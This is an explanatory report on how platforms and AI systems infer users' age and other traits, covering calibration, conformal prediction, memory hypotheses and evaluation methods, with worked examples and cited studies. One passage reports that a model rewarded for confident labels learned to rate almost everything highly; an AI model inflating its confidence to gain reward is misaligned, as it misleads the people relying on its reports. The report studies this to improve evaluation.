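Discord, a chat platform, also estimates age from behavior. Its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* lists signals such as how long an account has existed, whether it has a payment method on file, and which kinds of servers (group chat communities) the user has joined. The company says it doesn't use message content. It assigns an age group only when the model's confidence is high, and otherwise asks the user to confirm their age.

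Platforms can also leave users unclassified. Discord tells some users that it doesn't yet have enough information to place their account in an age group. In the meantime, they get additional safety protections but can still message friends and join voice calls. They need to confirm their age only if they want access to restricted content or settings. This keeps belief separate from action, because Discord limits what these users can do without claiming that they are teenagers.

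In September 2026, Discord announced that more than 90% of its users would not have to confirm their age. That figure shows how often the system reaches a decision or doesn't need one. It doesn't measure how often the system is right, since a system that classified every user as an adult wouldn't have to ask anyone either.

The online gaming platform Roblox says it uses separate models for numerical records of activity, text, and summaries of how each person uses the platform (Roblox, 2026). Each model estimates the probability that a user belongs to each of several age bands. Another model combines these probabilities into what the company calls a calibrated estimate.

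This format keeps information that a single label would discard. A user might have a 20% chance of being under 16, a 50% chance of being 16 or 17 and a 30% chance of being an adult. The label "16 to 17" would be the best single guess, but it would have a 50% chance of being wrong. With all three probabilities, a platform could apply one threshold to features meant for adults and another to features unsuitable for younger children.

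The summaries of use come from the same kind of data that Roblox uses to predict what someone will want to play next. A platform with a recommendation system may therefore need little or no new data to estimate age. This makes the method cheap and easy to apply to everyone, and means users may not notice it.

### Child safety and privacy

The child-safety argument for estimating users' ages begins with teenagers already using these products. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. Children can enter a false birth date when they register, so a platform that relies on that date will give many minors the adult version. Some companies could ban minors, but Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios (*OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026) that teenagers without a safe space will go to "a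 less safe model experience". Estimating age from behavior lets a company protect some of the children who lied about their age, without asking every user for identification.

Privacy advocates object both to the estimates and to what happens when they fail. ChatGPT users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can avoid it by verifying their age with Persona, if verification is available for their account, but they have to give that company a selfie or an ID. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction.

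EFF, a digital rights group, argues that such promises are hard to verify because platforms are closed-source and outside audits are limited. It expects identity data to leak eventually through hacks, configuration errors or companies keeping the data too long. An adult who uses a platform anonymously, perhaps to discuss their health or sexuality, risks more from a leak than one who already posts under their real name. The estimated harm of restricting an adult should therefore include the risk of the identity check as well as the inconvenience. If that risk doubled the harm, the 10% threshold would rise to 18%.

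Some of this burden is avoidable. Discord now lets adults confirm their age without an ID or a selfie, for example with a credit card. More accurate estimates would also mean fewer adults have to prove their age, but a platform may need to analyze more of people's behavior to make them. Discord does without any information it could get from messages, while OpenAI uses the general topics of conversations.

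Avoiding behavioral estimates doesn't remove the conflict. In the UK, Discord applies its protective settings to everyone by default instead of using its model to assign age groups. Its model therefore can't misclassify adults as teenagers, but every adult who wants full access has to confirm their age through a check.

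## How should a profiling system state its uncertainty?

The cost-based rules for restricting an account or demanding repayment work only if the probability that goes into them is roughly right. A system can calculate such a probability by starting from the base rate and adjusting it for each trace. The size of each adjustment is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the trait who leave the trace, divided by the share of people without the trait who leave it:

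odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The detector in the first section flagged 90% of the people with a trait and 10% of the people without it, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. The odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or 32% as before.

A trace that a system looks for and doesn't find is also evidence. Suppose that 40% of people with a trait leave a certain trace, compared with 20% of everyone else. Finding the trace doubles the odds that a person has the trait, and not finding it multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If a system looks for five independent traces of this kind and finds two, the probability rises only from 5% to 8%. A system that counted only the two it found would report 17%.

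### When five traces have one cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the traces are independent among people with the trait and among people without it, and behavioral traces often aren't. Suppose 5% of users are depressed, and a system records one user sending messages after midnight, logging in late, ordering food at 2 a.m., streaming music at 3 a.m. and doing nothing before noon. If each trace doubles the odds of depression, multiplying all five ratios raises the odds by a factor of 32 and the probability from 5% to 63%.

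Someone who has just started a night job would also leave all five traces. If the traces all reflect being awake at night, and that is twice as common among depressed people, then together they only double the odds of depression, which makes its probability about 10%.

| Number of traces | Probability if independent | Probability if all have one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% |
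| 5 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 10% |

Real traces usually fall between the two columns. A late login is an imperfect sign of being awake at night, so a second or third trace adds a little. However, if the traces are linked to depression only through sleep, even a thousand of them can only establish that the user is awake at night, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 2. A system can therefore become more confident as it collects data without learning anything new about the trait.

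The best remedy is to measure how many people with and without the trait leave all five traces. A regression model fitted to all the traces at once does something similar, because it gives little extra weight to a trace that repeats the others. If there are too few people whose trait is known, a developer can group traces by their likely cause and count each group once.

### Scoring the stated probabilities

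Developers can check a system's probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better. A claim made with 90% confidence contributes 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false. A system that always states 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

If a system states a probability of *p* for a claim whose real chance of being true is *q*, its expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggeration always raises the expected score. The second term is large for claims close to a coin flip and small for near certainties. A low score therefore requires both calibration and informative evidence.

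Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, used the Brier score to test a system called a general user model, or GUM. It takes in emails or screenshots, and a language model writes claims about the user in ordinary sentences. Each claim has a confidence score from 1 to 10, a score for how quickly it goes out of date, links to the supporting observations and a short explanation. After a wedding invitation appears on the screen, for example, the system might give full confidence to the claim that the user is invited but only 0.4 to the claim that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

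When the language model writes a new claim, the system retrieves related older ones, favoring recent claims. The model then revises them using all the evidence and can raise or lower their confidence. A claim whose confidence falls to zero stays on file, but searches no longer return it by default.

In the test, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails. Each then judged ten claims from each of three versions:

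| Version | Claims judged accurate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 |
| Without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74% | No confidence scores |

Retrieval had little effect on how often the claims were true, but it greatly improved the confidence scores. Without retrieval, the scores were worse than assigning 50% to every claim. In the full system, every claim with the top confidence score was judged accurate, and most of the calibration error came from underconfidence.

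The score of 0.17 is still only slightly better than the 0.18 that a system would get by attaching 76% to every claim (0.76 × 0.24). Raising the confidence scores to correct the underconfidence might widen that gap. Some of the claims were also easy to get right, such as the claim that the participant was aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most adults.

Five other people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled claims accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues describe this result as calibrated too, although always stating 50% would have scored better. They again attribute the error to underconfidence, which can produce a score that high. A system that is right 79% of the time but always states 45% confidence scores about 0.28.

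An example in the paper shows that revision can also raise confidence too far. The system recorded first that the user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It revised these into the claim that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10. The claim may well be true, since the first author admits to the habit, but two observations don't justify certainty about a broader claim than either supports.

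### Giving the arithmetic to a formula

One way to prevent such jumps is to use the language model to read the evidence and a fixed formula to combine it. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, AI YOU, which builds a 22-part profile of a person from conversations. For a trait on a scale from 0 to 1, the language model outputs a value and its confidence *c* in that value. The formula treats the value as a measurement with a variance of 1 − *c* and averages it with the current estimate, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. The sum of the two weights becomes the new estimate's weight.

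Suppose the estimate of someone's extraversion is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25, and the model infers a value of 0.8 from a message, with a confidence of 0.75. The inferred value also has a variance of 0.25, so the estimate moves halfway, to 0.65, and its variance halves to 0.125. After five such messages, the estimate is 0.75 and the variance is 0.042.

This is correct if the messages are independent evidence. If all five describe the same party, the estimate should have stayed near 0.65, with three times the variance. AI YOU gives less weight to traits that appear only under weak contextual support, but the formula cannot account for a shared cause.

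The formula also relies on the confidence that the language model reports. If the reported confidence is 1, the variance drops to its minimum of 0.001, and a single remark fixes the trait to within about 0.06. This is risky, since one model in Lee's study of age guesses reported an average confidence of 88% but did no better than chance.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 483 social media texts and 2,466 personal essays by people with known personality scores. They report the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For GPT-5.4, the error on the social media texts fell from 0.109 with a plain prompt to 0.071 with AI YOU. On the essays, it fell from 0.326 to 0.214, which is still a large gap of about 21 percentage points.

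The estimates themselves barely improved. The essay writers were labeled only as high (1) or low (0) on each trait, so answering 0.5 every time would give a typical error of 0.5. GPT-5.4's typical error was 0.491 with the plain prompt and 0.479 with AI YOU. The main benefit of AI YOU was less unjustified confidence about people whose essays revealed little. The test presented each text as a single message, so it couldn't measure whether confidence grows too fast over a long conversation.

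### Ranges and sets in place of labels

A system can also express uncertainty by giving several possible answers, such as "18 to 34", instead of one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, chooses these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate fixed in advance. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, it requires no assumptions about the model or the distribution of the data. Suppose that a platform wants sets that contain a user's true age group 90% of the time:

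1. The platform trains a model that gives each age group a probability.
2. It takes 99 people whose ages it knows and whose data it did not use for training. Each person's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to their true age group, so a high score means a bad miss.
3. It sorts the scores and finds the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that this score is 0.85.
4. For a new user, it keeps every age group that would have a score of 0.85 or less, which means every group with a probability of at least 15%.

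If the model gives a new user a 12% chance of being under 18, 55% of being 18 to 24, 25% of being 25 to 34 and 8% of being older, the set is 18 to 34.

The method works because a new user from the same population as the other 99 people is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so their score has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce larger sets. It may not hold if the 99 people were survey volunteers and the new user is a teenager pretending to be an adult.

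The number of people with known answers matters too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that with too few, the method returns every possible answer. For a 90% target, this happens with fewer than nine people. With 99, the rate a platform achieves still depends on which 99 it used. That rate averages 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 points, by the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). With 999, the standard deviation would be about 1 point.

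For someone being profiled, the main limitation is that the 90% is an average over people. Suppose nine out of ten users are under 40. If the sets contain the right age group for 95% of them but only 45% of older users, the overall rate is still 90%. Such a difference is plausible, given that the model Zaman and Garimella tested on chat histories identified none of the users aged 45 or over.

Better engineering can't turn the average into a guarantee for each person. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) considers a method whose sets must include the right answer at least 90% of the time for every possible combination of traces, in every possible population. When a combination is so detailed that no two people share it, the sets must include at least 90% of all the options on average. A method could do equally well without using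 the person's data, by returning every option 90% of the time and no options the other 10%.

Stronger guarantees require either extra assumptions or a more limited goal. If the relationship between a trait and the traces is a straight line and the errors follow a bell curve, a standard regression can give valid ranges for each combination of traces. A platform can instead set separate thresholds for groups it can identify, such as new users. This approach resembles multicalibration and also needs enough people in each group.

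Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, means little without the size of the sets. A set that lists every age group always contains the right answer but gives no information about the person's age. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a user can get more confidence only by accepting larger sets.

AI YOU's sets, for example, were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time and did so 92% to 98% of the time. They included 2.3 to 2.9 options on average, but Lin and colleagues don't state how many options there were in total. If there were three, the sets ruled out very little. For the essays, the right answer was always either high or low. A set listing both would always have contained it, whereas AI YOU's sets were larger on average and contained it 92% to 94% of the time.

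### The price of abstention

When a set would include nearly every option, a system that can only give single labels should abstain. In *CONF-PROFILE*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured what a system loses by abstaining. Their system, Conf-Profile, infers the age, gender, industry, occupation, education and life stage of people who use Douyin, a Chinese video app. It works from key phrases about the videos each person watched, searched for or posted, and from anything their profile discloses.

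Every attribute has an "Unknown" option. The model rates its confidence in each label from 1 to 5, and any label rated below a threshold becomes "Unknown". Li and colleagues compared the results with questionnaire answers from 1,000 users. Precision is the share of the system's labels that are correct, and recall measures how much of the available information it finds.

| Lowest rating accepted | Precision | Recall |
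|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 85% |
| 2 | 66% | 75% |
| 3 | 69% | 62% |
| 4 | 72% | 46% |
| 5 | 77% | 30% |

Accepting only labels with the highest rating cut recall by almost two-thirds, and 23% of those labels were still wrong. The ratings are useful for ranking labels, but they aren't probabilities. Li and colleagues divide the scores into five groups of about equal size, which they call calibration. A 5 therefore means that a label is among those the system is most confident in, but it doesn't indicate how often such labels are right.

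Experiments by Li and colleagues also show how training can make a confidence score useless. The training data had no correct answers, so the researchers rewarded the model for labels that agreed with a vote among its own repeated answers, and gave larger rewards for confident labels. When they used confidence ratings that the model gave during training, it learned to rate almost everything highly. Precision then stayed between 61% and 62% at every confidence threshold, so the ratings no longer distinguished good labels from bad ones. The researchers avoided this by using ratings recorded before training. A reward based on the Brier score would not encourage exaggeration, but it requires correct answers.

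### Keeping guesses separate from facts

A system can also lose track of its uncertainty when it stores a guess. The memory pilot by Sun and colleagues showed how unsupported guesses can accumulate in a profile. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot memory that labels each entry as a fact or a hypothesis. When a message is new but doesn't clearly contradict the memory, the system stores a hypothesis. A hypothesis that restates something the user said or did starts with a weight between 0.60 and 0.70, and one about an inferred trait, mood or goal starts between 0.50 and 0.59. The system relabels a hypothesis as a fact only when further support raises its weight to 0.80.

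In PreCoMem, inferred traits fade if nothing supports them, and facts lose weight when the user contradicts them. Each entry links to the original conversation, which the system never edits. This caution didn't make the memory less useful in tests. On a benchmark of questions about long conversations, PreCoMem answered 85.1% correctly with GPT-4.1, compared with 84.0% for the best alternative. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the stored hypotheses about users are true.

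Repeated support is also weaker protection than it seems. Each supporting message raises an inferred trait's weight *w* to *w* + *η*(1 − *w*), where a language model sets *η*. If *η* is 0.3, a trait that starts at 0.55 is classified as a fact after three supporting messages, even if all three are about the same bad week.

The Japanese bank's profile of customers who pay a housekeeping and childcare company shows what a better record might contain:

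| | Label only | Record that keeps the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Busy dual-income parent | Possibly a dual-income parent |
| Probability | None | 45%, by the model's own unchecked estimate |
| Provenance | None | Inferred from payments to a company that also offers elderly care |
| Expiry | None | Recalculate after six months |

Expiry dates should depend on the trait. A birth date never expires, but a record that someone is pregnant is certainly out of date after a year. GUM gives each claim its own rate of decay and uses it to rank older claims lower in search results without changing their confidence. If a system reduces a claim's probability as the evidence ages, the probability should return to the base rate rather than fall to zero, which would amount to a confident claim that the person lacks the trait.

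Provenance makes it possible to trace an error. One participant in the email test found that the system had made a false claim about their interests, with fairly high confidence, based on a phishing email. If every claim links to its evidence, the system can find and delete everything else it inferred from that email.

People can also correct claims themselves if they can see them. GUM lets users edit, delete and add claims, and Lin and colleagues say that any real use of AI YOU would require a similar option. A correction should also stop the system from making the same inference again from the same traces. But not everyone wants to read their profile. In the screen study, the system inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another was struggling to fix bugs. One person found claims like these judgmental, and another would have hidden claims about their abilities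 even if they were true. Many people will never look at their profile, so a system shouldn't treat a lack of corrections as confirmation, the way Robodebt treated a lack of replies from recipients.

### What people do with a confidence label

Stating uncertainty helps only if it changes what people do. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles.

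For eight puzzles, the advice was labeled high-confidence when it was right and low-confidence when it was wrong, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. For seven puzzles, the researchers reversed the labels, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong advice when the confidence was high and to reject right advice when it was low, so underconfidence is a problem even when the answer is correct.

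The benefit in practice is probably smaller than 20 points. In the eight puzzles, high-confidence advice was always right, whereas even a perfectly calibrated system is sometimes wrong when it is 90% confident. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the result. And people can check advice about a logic puzzle by working through it themselves, but an official usually can't check a stranger's profile that way.

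Participants rated the advice as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 when it was low). Whether the confidence was justified mattered much less (2.21 compared with 2.09). A company that adjusts its system to please users could therefore make it more confident without making it more accurate.

Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in words because people interpret percentages differently, and earlier studies had treated 75% as either high or medium confidence. But "high" could mean anything from 70% to 99%. A profiling system could give both a word and a number and name the reference class, as in "uncertain: about 3 in 10 users with this pattern have the trait".

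### The cost of caution

A system that reports or acts on only near-certain inferences will miss people who need help. Suppose the detector in the first section, whose flags were right 32% of the time, is used to find people at risk of self-harm. A service that required a probability of 50% before offering help would offer it to nobody. If the service showed a helpline number to all 140 people flagged, it would reach 45 of the 50 at risk, but would also show the number to 95 people who didn't need it.

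Caution also makes personalization less useful. To decide whether to show a suggestion, GUM's assistant uses a threshold that weighs benefit against harm, like the one for restricting accounts. If the benefit of a good suggestion is four times the harm of an unwanted one, and withholding a good one does no harm beyond losing that benefit, the threshold is a 20% chance that the suggestion is good. Requiring 90% would discard most of the good suggestions. In the five-person study, participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a plan for moving house that took account of their roommate, budget and move-in date. But the assistant often made suggestions too readily. A language model estimates the benefits and harms, and errors in its estimates can make the assistant interrupt too often or too rarely.

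A system can avoid much of this trade-off by asking the person. One participant got useful help from the assistant's guesses, but suggested that it check with users when its confidence was low. Suppose a system puts the probability of a trait at 10% based on the five late-night traces, and that 75% of people with the trait would say yes to a direct question, compared with 1.5% of people without it. A yes would raise the probability to 84%, and a no would lower it to about 3%. For a sensitive trait such as depression, the question reveals the system's inference, so it may be better to ask whether the person would like support.

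## How can an evaluator detect a confident claim that the evidence does not support?

An evaluator can find out whether a claim about a person is true by asking them, but the answer can't show whether the system had a good reason to make the claim. Suppose a system knows only that a user is a software engineer and states that the user is single. If the user is single, the claim is true, but the system would have made the same claim about a married engineer.

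| | The evidence justified the claim | The evidence did not justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | A customer who buys dog food every month has a dog | The engineer is single |
| The claim is false | The customer buys the food for a neighbor's dog | The engineer is married |

A test that checked only truth would pass the lucky guess about the engineer and fail the well-supported claim about the neighbor's dog. Even a calibrated system will be wrong on one in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence, so one false claim doesn't prove overconfidence. An evaluator therefore has to check truth over many claims, but can often judge support one claim at a time.

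To check whether a claim is true, the evaluator needs facts about the person from outside the system, whereas checking whether the evidence supports it requires a record of what the system had seen. The over-inference rate that Sun and colleagues measured in MirageBench, for example, concerns only support.

### Auditing claims against their evidence

Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, checked support on a large scale. Ten people agreed to the release of their anonymized conversations with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend. The conversations lasted between 36 and 120 days and contained 27,218 messages. Language models extracted claims about each person and had to cite the messages behind each claim. Of 7,176 candidate claims, the researchers rejected 2,654, or 37%:

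| Reason for rejection | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim cited no message | 1,508 |
| The cited messages did not contain the claim | 693 |
| The cited messages were not reliable enough to establish the claim | 453 |

A simple program can catch a claim that cites nothing. The other 1,146 rejected claims cited messages, so a person or a model had to read those messages to find the problem. One typical error was recording a person's hopes as facts.

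After merging duplicates and adding claims missed in the first pass, the researchers had 3,580 claims. They later re-audited 3,378 of them. Only 1,471 were fully supported as written, 1,025 needed repair, and 455 had no adequate support. The rest needed further review or had some weak evidence removed. A citation therefore does not prove that a claim is supported, but it makes the claim easy to check.

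These figures don't show how many claims were false, because the researchers compared the claims with the conversations and did not ask the ten people whether the rejected claims were true. The 37% also comes from only one extraction system, which proposed claims freely because a later step would filter them.

### Tests that separate evidence from guesswork

An evaluator can change the system's input and check whether its claims change too. This can reveal more than an audit, often with less reading, because an audit requires someone to read the evidence behind every claim.

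| Test | What it checks | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions that the evidence can't answer | Support | The system guesses when it should abstain |
| Include people who defy a stereotype | Support | The system relies on the person's group |
| Swap in another person's traces | Support | Its confidence doesn't depend on the traces |
| Compare with a system that has only demographics | Support | The traces add little to what the group suggests |
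| Ask open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones | Truth | The list of options made the task easier |
| Observe ordinary tasks as well as direct questions | Support | The system is careful only when someone asks about the evidence |
| Add contradicting evidence later | Support | The system keeps claims after losing the reason for them |
| Compare stated confidence with recorded facts | Truth | The stated confidence is too high or too low |

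To test whether a system abstains when it should, an evaluator needs questions the evidence does not answer. Behnam and colleagues included 63 such questions among the 3,312 they asked about their participants. One memory system declined to answer 80% of them, averaged across the ten participants. Another system, Supermemory, declined all of one participant's unanswerable questions but only 63% of another's.

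The evaluator needs to include answerable questions, because a system that declined every question would otherwise get a perfect score. In the same study, a model that judged whether questions could be answered rejected 40% of the answerable ones. Running the test both with and without "unknown" as a listed option is also useful, because the models in DAIQ behaved very differently in the two versions.

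An evaluator can check whether a system relies on a group stereotype by testing it on people who don't fit the stereotype. Suppose that 85% of the nurses who use a service are women, and the system labels every nurse a woman with 85% confidence. Among these users, it will be right 85% of the time and perfectly calibrated. On a test panel with equal numbers of male and female nurses, it will be right only 50% of the time and wrong about every man, which shows that it bases the label on occupation.

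But the evaluator shouldn't measure calibration on that panel, because men are much more common in it than among real users. Behnam and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied how often a message depends on something said before the current exchange. Only 3.4% of the messages in their random sample did, which gave them 40 cases to study. They found 364 more by searching the remaining messages, but used only the random sample to estimate how common such messages are. An evaluator of a profiling system likewise needs a random sample to measure calibration and a deliberately unusual one to find weaknesses.

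An evaluator can test whether a system's confidence depends on a person's behavioral data by replacing that data with someone else's. Suppose a system reads Maya's messages and states with 85% confidence that she is looking for a new job. The evaluator keeps Maya's age and occupation but replaces her messages with those of Tom, who never mentions work, and asks about the same claim. If 20% of people of Maya's age and occupation are looking for a job, the system's confidence should fall to about 20%. If it stays at 85%, Maya's messages had little effect on the original claim.

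The most demanding version of the swap uses someone of the same age, gender and occupation, because then only individual evidence can explain a difference in the system's confidence. Confidence should barely change for claims that are true of most people. For example, a system should be nearly as sure that Tom sometimes worries about money as it is about Maya. Such a claim may be well supported, but it reveals almost nothing about Maya in particular.

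An evaluator can measure how much the traces add to the system's accuracy by comparing the system with a demographic baseline, in which the same model receives only a person's age, gender and similar facts. One set of digital twins with rich personal data beat this baseline by only 0.2 percentage points. For some traits, though, the baseline is too easy to beat. Behnam and colleagues cite a study of 124 people in which demographics explained about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people answered questions. For attitudes and habits, a better comparison is a system that receives only what the person has plainly stated about themselves, because any improvement over it comes from inference.

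Open-ended questions remove the list of options, and every model in Lee's study did worse on the teenager's exam answer without that list. But open-ended answers are harder to score. When three AI systems rebuilt the profiles in *RealCompanion*, every run missed 62% of the recorded demographic details. Most of these misses were differences in wording, because the scoring gave no credit for a correct paraphrase of someone's occupation. The evaluator should decide before the test which answers count as equivalent and how close an estimate must be.

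Direct questions can make a system look more careful than it is in ordinary tasks, as they did in MirageBench. Small differences in presentation can also change its behavior. Behnam and colleagues gave a model the same ten earlier messages under two headings. The model referred to the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the messages were labeled "retrieved memories" than when they were labeled as earlier turns from the chat, even if the reply needed nothing from the past. An evaluator should therefore test the system with the product's own instructions and memory format, since a simplified copy may behave differently.

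In the last test of support, the evaluator adds evidence against an earlier claim. Suppose a system is 80% confident that a user is vegetarian, and the user then writes something that a non-vegetarian is ten times as likely to write as a vegetarian. The odds fall from 4 to 0.4, so the confidence should fall to about 29%. An irrelevant message of the same length should leave the confidence almost unchanged. The evaluator should also distinguish a correction ("I was never vegetarian") from a change ("I stopped being vegetarian last month"), because after a change, the old claim is still true of the past.

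Behnam and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, HorizonBench, in which the preferences of 360 simulated users changed over time. All 25 models tested chose the outdated preference disproportionately often. It is unknown whether they would do so as often with real people.

### How many claims does a calibration test need?

To measure calibration, the evaluator needs traits with reliable records, such as birth dates or verified employment. The system makes its claims and states its confidence before anyone compares them with the records. The evaluator then groups the claims by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are true. The Brier score can summarize the result in one number, but the groups show which confidence levels are inaccurate.

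Small tests can rule out very little. The table below uses Wilson's formula from the dispute over violence-risk scores. The formula is valid here if the claims are independent, because *n* is the number of claims checked.

| Correct claims | Accuracy | 95% interval | Is a stated confidence of 95% plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% | Yes |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% | Barely ruled out |
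| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87–92% | No |

If a company claims 95% confidence and gets 18 of 20 claims right, the result is consistent with 95% accuracy but also with 72%, so it doesn't confirm the company's claim. Even 20 out of 20 gives a confidence interval that starts at 84%. If a system's real accuracy is 90%, an evaluator needs roughly 200 independent claims for an 80% chance of ruling out 95% accuracy.

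Claims about one person are usually not independent. If a system mistakes a mother's browsing for her son's, it may get his age, occupation, income and marital status wrong together. Those are four errors with one cause. A common approximation for the effective number of independent claims is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of claims, *m* is the number per person, and *ρ* is the correlation between being right about one claim and being right about another for the same person. With ten claims about each of ten people and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 claims are worth about 27 independent ones. If 90 are correct, the 95% interval widens from 83–94% to about 73–97%, and the evaluator can no longer rule out 95%.

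Adding more people therefore helps more than adding claims about the same people. Behnam and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole participants when they compared methods. A computer draws ten participants at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result with all of each chosen person's data. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The intervals are wide because there were only ten participants, and especially because two of them wrote or received 73% of the messages.

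Average calibration, like the average coverage of prediction sets, can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose that a system states 90% confidence in one claim about each of 1,000 users:

| Group | Users | Correct claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| 60 and over | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All users | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall figure matches the stated confidence exactly, but claims about older users are correct only slightly more than half the time. If the sample had included only ten older users and the system had been right about five, the interval for that group would have run from 24% to 76%. That range is too wide to be useful, so the evaluator would have had to recruit more older people.

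In *RealCompanion*, a memory search method that just returned the latest messages found one needed for the reply in 95.9% of cases overall, but in only 2.2% of cases where the needed message was far back in the conversation.

Giving each person or group equal weight can make a small group's errors more visible, but it can also let a few cases distort the average. On the messages that depended on something far back, a keyword search succeeded 24.8% of the time overall and 42.4% of the time when averaged across participants. The second figure was higher largely because one participant had a single such message, on which the search succeeded. None of the four participants with at least five such messages had a success rate above 40%. A report should therefore give the result and the number of cases for each group as well as any average.

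### Where self-reports go wrong

No official record exists of a person's personality, mood or habits, so evaluators often compare a system's claims with what people report about themselves. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, tested a system that rates how people communicate at work. Twenty employees of one organization supplied 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats. A language model searched these for examples of 23 traits, such as talkativeness, and used the examples to rate each person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements. The employees rated themselves on the same statements.

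The two ratings matched exactly in 23.8% of 1,840 comparisons, while choosing numbers at random would have produced about 20%. The ratings differed by 1.39 points on average. Always answering 3 would have given an average difference of 1.2 if the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and less if they clustered near the middle.

The system did better at judging which statements best described a given person, with an average correlation of 0.39. But part of that correlation may reflect what most people have in common, since few employees would say that they humiliate colleagues. The correlations for telling employees apart on the six broad dimensions ranged from 0.48 for expressiveness to −0.03 for manipulating others' impressions.

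A mismatch between the system's rating and an employee's self-rating doesn't show which is wrong. The employees reviewed the system's ratings trait by trait, alongside the examples behind them. In 411 reviews, they rejected the system's rating 142 times and changed their own 73 times, either adopting the system's rating or choosing a compromise. One person had said they didn't often make others laugh, but changed their mind after seeing examples. Shang and colleagues interpret such changes as evidence of bias in the self-ratings, but some employees may instead have deferred to the system. To find out, an evaluator could show some people an altered rating and see how often they move toward it.

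In other cases, the self-report was probably better. On average, the system rated employees 1.69 points higher on preciseness than they rated themselves. The average absolute difference was also 1.69, so the system rated essentially every employee as more precise than they rated themselves. People often edit workplace messages before sending them, so the writer can seem more precise than they feel. The system also rated some employees as dominant in conversation, and one of them pointed out that any teammate in the same meetings would have looked dominant too.

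The system also gave low ratings when it found no examples of a trait, although sometimes it should have abstained. Finding no angry outbursts in 90 days of transcripts is reasonable evidence that someone rarely shouts at colleagues, but finding no visible hurt is much weaker evidence that criticism doesn't affect them. The system underrated defensiveness by 1.80 points on average, and one employee explained that comments did affect them emotionally but they didn't show it in writing.

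A second experiment shows that people can judge a profile differently from what a system does with it. The employees ranked three possible replies in each of ten workplace situations. They preferred the reply based on the ASPECT profile 42.5% of the time, a generic reply 32.5% of the time, and a reply based on their own self-ratings 25% of the time. This doesn't prove that the system's ratings were more accurate than the self-ratings, because the ASPECT replies also drew on examples of the employees' real conversations.

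### AI judges and shared mistakes

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a language model as the judge. It can work well on simple questions. In *RealCompanion*, the judge and a human checker agreed closely on whether a reply matched the reference (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on how well it matched (0.55). An evaluator should therefore ask the judge for clear decisions, such as whether a message supports a specific claim, rather than fine-grained scores.

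When checking whether the evidence supports a claim, the judge should see the same evidence as the system but not the recorded answer, which could make a lucky guess look reasonable. The judge needs that answer only when checking whether the claim is true. Judges can also favor longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own output. Behnam and colleagues reduced the effect of position by shuffling the candidate replies.

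Agreement between models is not evidence that they are right. The personality ratings described in an earlier section were almost identical across repeated runs but barely matched people's own answers. When three AI systems wrote descriptions of the ten *RealCompanion* participants, two runs of the same system overlapped by at least 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and different systems overlapped by 0.86 to 0.88, but their overlap with the reference descriptions was only about 0.7. For every hundred entries that matched the reference, the systems added roughly seventy to eighty that did not. A judge with the same tendencies could easily approve those additions.

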